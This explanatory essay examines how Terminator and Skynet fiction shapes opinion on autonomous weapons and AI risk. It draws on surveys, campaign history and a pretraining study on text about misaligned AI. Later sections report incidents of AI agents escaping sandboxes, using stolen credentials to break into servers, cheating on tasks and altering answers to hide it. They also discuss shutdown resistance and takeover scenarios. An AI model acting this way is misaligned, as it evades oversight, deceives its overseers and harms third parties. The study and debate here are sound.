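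Heavy viewers of robot films could be more likely to oppose autonomous weapons even if the films changed nobody's mind, because people who already distrust machines may find such films more appealing. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 have distrusted machines since childhood and oppose autonomous weapons, while the other 60 do neither. If 30 of the 40 watch a lot of robot films but only 15 of the 60 do, there are 45 heavy viewers and 55 light viewers. Two thirds of the heavy viewers (30 of 45) oppose the weapons, compared with fewer than one in five of the light viewers (10 of 55).

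The effect of question order is harder to explain in this way, because the researchers decided who answered the film questions first. It suggests that thinking about films affected the fans' answers. But answering those questions first may only have brought out distrust they already had. The effect also appeared in only one part of the sample, so it rests on far fewer than 1,000 people.

Young and Carpenter's experiment cannot establish their conclusion that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population. Asking people about films tests whether a reminder changes their answers that day, not how thirty years of such films have affected them. If most Americans already connect armed robots with *The Terminator*, neither a reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" adds much. People who have not seen the film are also a poor comparison group because they have heard about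 it anyway, much as people who skipped *The Day After* had heard weeks of argument about it.

For *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (2011), the British researchers Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and measured their attitudes to robots with a standard questionnaire. People who had seen more of the films felt more positive about robots. The correlation was 0.28, so film-watching accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes. Attitudes were slightly warmer among people who had seen *Wall-E*, *Moon* or *Bicentennial Man*, which have likeable robots. Seeing *The Terminator* was not significantly linked to attitudes.

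Nearly half of these people were at a London event where the audience dressed up to see *Blade Runner*, so they were hardly typical. Riek and colleagues suspected that people who enjoy science fiction are more interested in technology to begin with. The two results may not conflict, since Riek and colleagues asked about dealing with robots in general, while Young and Carpenter asked about robots that kill.

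### What does move opinion

Claims about what the weapons would do affect opinion more clearly than reminders of films do. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated a version of Carpenter's question and found a similar baseline, with 48 per cent opposed, 38 per cent in favour and the rest unsure. Support rose when he gave other respondents scenarios in which the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) therefore describes opposition as "contextual".

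Horowitz and Carpenter disagreed about what this meant for a ban. Human Rights Watch had cited the Martens clause against autonomous weapons. The clause, a passage in the Hague Convention of 1899, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the law of war has no specific rule. Horowitz thought it too early to say that public opposition made the clause apply. Carpenter replied in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that leading questions can get almost any response. Horowitz had invited people to imagine the weapons' advantages but never robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians. In her view, he had measured when people will set their conscience aside rather than what it tells them.

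Horowitz replied that he had left out the harmful scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He argued that most people know little about the subject, so their first answer may not be a settled opinion. Carpenter has the stronger argument about conscience, since a weapon that saves one's own soldiers may still be wrong. Horowitz's result is more useful for judging the influence of films. A few words about soldiers' lives or military effectiveness shifted answers, so many Americans cannot have held a fixed view of these weapons, from *The Terminator* or any other source.

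Later experiments have continued to vary the weapon rather than the films. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied a system's autonomy and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. Such experiments can identify the features that worry people but cannot trace the worry to a film or anything else in their past.

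When Carpenter let people explain their views, most opponents of the weapons gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgment and for somebody to be accountable when a machine makes a mistake. Only a few mentioned science fiction. When Americans talk about AI more generally, they do bring up fictional versions, along with everyday uses and broad thoughts about technology, and Riek and colleagues found that people asked them about *The Terminator* more often than about any real robot. But people may mention a film without having based their opinion on it. They may also be influenced by films without mentioning them, since, as Horowitz pointed out, moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words.

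### Campaigners and the Terminator problem

Films might also affect politics by influencing the people who run campaigns, even if they don't change public opinion. Carpenter (2016) studied this in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* by interviewing leading campaigners and attending their events. Her earlier account in Good Authority suggests that science fiction at first held campaigners back. Journalists were already comparing military robots to the Terminator in 2007. When a group of worried scientists and philosophers later asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because they thought the subject would look like science fiction. The international campaign did not start until April 2013.

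By then the campaigners had decided they could not avoid the comparison, so they adopted the name "killer robots" and tried to move quickly on to the law of war. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the formal debate. Only defenders of the weapons brought up science fiction, and they used it to dismiss the campaign as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead.

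Carpenter was defending the campaign when she wrote this, and her description is slightly oversimplified. She blamed newspaper editors for most of the Hollywood headlines, but *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* cites two 2014 pieces by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". They appeared on the websites of the campaign and of Human Rights Watch, with no newspaper editor involved. The campaigners therefore used science fiction to get attention, even if they kept it out of their legal arguments. Carpenter's surveys give little reason to think that it persuaded anyone.

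### When the audience is a language model

Researchers can train one language model, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots, on stories about hostile machines and keep those stories from another, because they choose the text each model learns from. They can only do something similar with people, whose exposure to such stories they can't control from childhood. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge collection of writing, which includes a great deal about AI, much of it about machines that turn on people.

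Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about badly behaved AI makes language models behave worse. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and varied how much of the text was about AI behaving well or badly. They then measured how often each model acted like a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Extra documents about misaligned AI notably increased this behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent.

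Developers normally train a model further after pretraining to make it helpful and safe. This later training weakened the effects but did not remove them. Tice and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider a model's behaviour when they choose its pretraining text.

This design is much stronger than that of any of the film surveys, because the models were trained on different texts that researchers chose for them. It reveals little about human audiences, since people do not learn by imitating every text they read and usually know when a story is fiction. The models were also small by the standards of 2026. The added documents about misaligned AI were synthetic texts rather than film scripts, whereas the writing about AI in ordinary training data mixes film plots with journalism, research papers and arguments on internet forums. To find out whether Skynet in particular makes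 a difference, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the *Terminator* material and one without.

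## How Skynet became the usual comparison for AI risk, and whether it fits

Most of what people now quote about Skynet comes from *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), including the date of the nuclear war, 29 August 1997, and its death toll of three billion. Journalists still expect readers to know these details. In The Daily News' *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026), the columnist Rich Lowry described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, as the equivalent of Skynet becoming self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997.

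Pictures also spread the comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained in a 2018 interview about journalists who put the Terminator on every article about AI risk. Skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, later quoted the interview. In 2019, the BBC News article *Why Terminator* reported that outlets used Terminator stills even for minor technical advances. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, said she skipped over them like adverts. The BBC article also carried a picture of a killer robot, and asked whether readers would have clicked without it.

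Military officials used the film to talk about weapons. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in 2016 of "the Terminator conundrum". He meant machines that could decide to kill before people had agreed on rules for them. James Cameron warned in 2023 that the weaponisation of AI was "the biggest danger", because nobody would be able to de-escalate. In a 2024 video he said that the "Skynet problem" was "an actual thing".

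Kellman and Bahr also reported that people were calling 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day", after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The model had no weapons, so the name now covered any AI system that its makers had failed to contain. Kellman and Bahr open by saying that Cameron "did warn us", but later concede that he probably wasn't trying to. By October, Euronews had used the film's title in the headline of an article about an AI apocalypse, *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026).

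### Counting the references

Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) claims that, for people who know pop culture, AI has "long been synonymous with Skynet". The Strategy Bridge's *AI in Fiction and the Future of War* claims that no other story matters as much in discussions of AI. Neither claim is a measurement, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often news stories about AI mention Skynet or the Terminator. The claim that the comparison is dominant therefore rests on examples like these, which are easy to find.

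The nearest count is of "killer robots" rather than Skynet. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) reports 480 uses of a "Killer Robots" frame in 125,567 American news articles that mentioned AI from 2012 to 2020, or about one for every 260 articles. As a share of AI coverage, the frame peaked in 2015, when the campaign against the weapons was especially active, and by 2020 it was the least common of the four frames tracked. The search terms included "human control" and "existential risk" but not "Terminator" or "Skynet", so the count might have missed an article that compared a chatbot to Skynet and probably included routine reports on a proposed weapons ban.

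Other studies suggest that news coverage of AI was mostly positive. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable network, found that most stories were positive, although runaway science was one of the two most common themes. Opgenhaffen, of KU Leuven in Belgium, found more optimism than pessimism in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* between 1985 and 2020.

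*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. Respondents in all four countries connected stories of an AI uprising with *The Terminator*. But more of them knew stories in which AI gives an army better weapons, and in their own words many worried about bad people using AI or machines malfunctioning. Bode and colleagues concluded that the Terminator image "might be less influential than widely assumed". This conclusion is tentative because they interpreted the answers without testing them statistically.

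### Does Skynet hate people?

Many people who worry about AI dislike the comparison. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, said on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021 that "crazy sci-fi" about robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject. Sam Harris, who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2018, called spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible was predicting them. Critics of the comparison fear a misaligned AI that would remove people because they might stop it from reaching some other goal, without feeling anything about them.

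skluug replied in 2022 that the films' two speeches about Skynet's motives mention a threat and an attempted shutdown, but never hatred. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine calls humanity a plague.

skluug is right about the dialogue, but an instrumental motive has to serve a further goal, and the films never say what Skynet wants apart from survival. Matthew Yglesias supplies a goal in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, his newsletter's defence of the comparison. He assumes that Skynet's makers told it to eliminate threats and that it decided everyone was one. This fits the first film well, though it is his inference. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a clearer case. It turns on the crew when they discuss disconnecting it, because it thinks this would endanger the mission.

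### Androids, and a war that people win

Another complaint is that the films put the danger in armed androids, so a computer without a body looks harmless. Yglesias answers that the AI risk in the films lies in the offscreen nuclear launch and "has nothing to do with Schwarzenegger", since a computer doesn't need arms or legs to fire a missile.

This reading of the plot is correct, but most people remember the android, because it is on screen for most of the film. skluug later conceded that the original post should have dealt with this, since someone who hears "yes, like Terminator" will probably picture a robot trampling on skulls. The android can also make armed machines look reassuring. Bode and colleagues point out that the sequel's android protects its human companions, obeys them and uses force with superhuman precision.

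The human resistance also holds out for years and finally beats the machines. People who expect AI to become far more capable than humans doubt there would be a war, because they think humans would lose at once. skluug accepts that Skynet's machines never do anything particularly clever, but says there would be no film if they did. On this view, the film's inaccuracy gives little reason to worry less, because the real risk is "worse than Terminator".

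That answer deals with how bad the danger is, but it leaves a practical problem. A viewer could conclude that people will have time to organise after they lose control. Yglesias draws the opposite lesson from *Terminator 2*, where the operators try to switch Skynet off too late. He thinks researchers have to work out how to make a powerful system safe before anyone builds one. (Skynet is also cleverer in that film than skluug allows, since it gets Russia to destroy its enemies for it.)

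### Failures that look nothing like the film

"What failure looks like", an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two kinds of failure. In the first, which involves no attack, people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, and gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they actually want. In the second, AI systems that seek influence take over when a crisis makes people unable to correct them.

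Dylan Matthews used both scenarios in a Vox article arguing that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator* but would be "creepier". He took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant control over resources in general, with the military as a central example, and that his second scenario "really is more like Terminator". Matthews's objection to the comparison therefore holds for the slow failure, which has no launch or date to watch for, but not for the violent one.

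Bryson told the BBC in 2019 that AI was "already helping us destroy our democracies". *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Timnit Gebru, a researcher on bias in AI, on pop culture's "huge power to shape peoples' thinking". The article warns that defence officials' talk of Terminators may hide duller military uses of AI, such as sorting data and advising commanders.

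Israel's Lavender system, one of these duller uses, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, according to an Israeli intelligence officer who spoke to the Associated Press. The Israeli military says that analysts and senior officers check targets independently. A Reddit user joked that Skynet had arrived under the name of Lavender. The joke drew attention to the system but misdescribed the problem, because Lavender has no aims of its own. The risk depends on how often its scores are wrong and how carefully officers check them, much as it does with the software General Cotton wants for nuclear planning.

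It is less clear that the films distract from such things. Bryson herself thought it was good to get people thinking about autonomous weapons. Imbrie and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of articles about AI used none of their four frames, so stories about killer robots cannot have displaced much other news.

The last worry is that the comparison is embarrassing. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green describing part of the AI safety community as "people who saw Terminator too many times". skluug suspects that most of the other objections come from fear of this kind of mockery. But people find the film silly partly because a machine exterminates humanity in it, so denying the resemblance and then describing the same event will only confuse them.

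skluug also called the denials "fundamentally dishonest", but later withdrew this as too idealistic, because busy engineers and officials decide quickly which ideas deserve a hearing. The disarmament organisations that at first refused to help the campaign against killer robots did just that. To show that films can help, skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win support for asteroid defence. Ord was not optimistic about repeating this for other dangers, though, and astronomers had recently watched a real comet hit Jupiter. Yglesias's compromise seems sensible. He would answer "Basically!" when somebody asks whether AI risk is like the Terminator, and then explain at once that he means Skynet and not the androids.

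### The dismissals of 2019

In 2019 some prominent researchers said that nothing like Skynet was coming. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, told the BBC "that's not going to happen". He reasoned that AI was still progressing only in very specific skills in controlled settings. This fairly described programs that played Go or recognised faces, but it does not describe later systems. A single language model can now hold a conversation, write software and break into another company's servers, as happened in July 2026.

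Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, told the BBC that he disliked the films because they did not match how people build AI systems. He thought superintelligent AI was "very far" off and that people should worry more about how humans abuse the technology. He has since become one of the best-known people warning that humans could lose control of AI. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called that year's security incidents a "real-world preview" of that loss of control. He now wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

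The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that intelligence helps a creature reach its goals but does not supply them. Humans, they wrote, want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun concluded that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve, and that it will serve whatever goals people set.

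This is a good argument against the idea that a machine would want to live for its own sake, which is one way to read Skynet. It does not work against a machine that seeks survival as a means to another goal. A computer ordered to defend a country cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no instincts. Evolution is also not necessarily confined to animals. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) cites the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think that AI able to evolve might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence.

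Zador and LeCun also predicted that even in the worst case robots would "remain under our command". *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, described AI agents that had, against instructions, escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. These agents were software rather than robots, but they were not under anyone's command at the time.

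LeCun has not changed his mind and says he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). That may well explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried.

That October, Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was only science fiction. Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, a Korean news report, gives his reasons. He said that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software they mostly repeat what people already know. Software is a large exception, because an AI system that is good at it can break into other computers. The people he disagrees with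 are worried about later systems, and few of them think that present ones could control humanity.

### Skynet and current concerns compared

| Feature | In the films | In current concerns | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | The government lets Skynet run strategic defence without human decisions | People give AI systems decisions that they can no longer check | Shared |
| Resistance to shutdown | Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off | An AI system avoids shutdown because it could not otherwise reach its goal | Shared, though LeCun rejects the fear |
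| Sudden self-awareness | Skynet wakes up 25 days after going online | AI could be dangerous without being self-aware; people disagree about how fast its abilities will grow | Self-awareness absent, suddenness disputed |
| A single system | One network controls everything | Some expect one system to pull ahead, others expect many | Disputed |
| Robot armies | Machines hunt the survivors | Autonomous weapons are a separate problem, and a takeover would not need them | Mostly absent |
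| Time travel | Skynet sends assassins into the past | Nobody is worried about this | Absent |

Lowry thinks the comparison fails on delegated authority, because people who have seen the films are unlikely to be foolish enough to give AI custody of nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese statements of 2024 support him, at least on the launch order. Yglesias is less confident because he thinks no military will give up AI that helps it fight while its rivals keep theirs. He likes *Terminator 3* (2003) for showing that the heroes of the second film only delayed Skynet when they blew up its research programme.

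An AI system may also gain access without permission, as the model that broke into Hugging Face did with stolen credentials. A nuclear command system should be much harder to break into than a start-up's servers, but Lowry himself wants safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear weapons and biological laboratories.

The evidence that AI systems would resist being shut down is less direct. The agents Bengio described escaped and hid what they had done in order to cheat on their tasks, not to stay switched on. Their behaviour supports the general idea of an instrumental motive, in which a system gets around its restrictions because they are in its way.

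The films take one side of a disagreement about how quickly AI could become dangerous and how many systems would be involved. skluug calls them a fairly faithful picture of the scenario that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, in which a single system quickly becomes able to endanger humanity. LeCun argues that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly become powerful enough to rule. Gradual progress could still lead to the slow failure Christiano describes, in which people lose control to many systems, none of them far ahead of the others.
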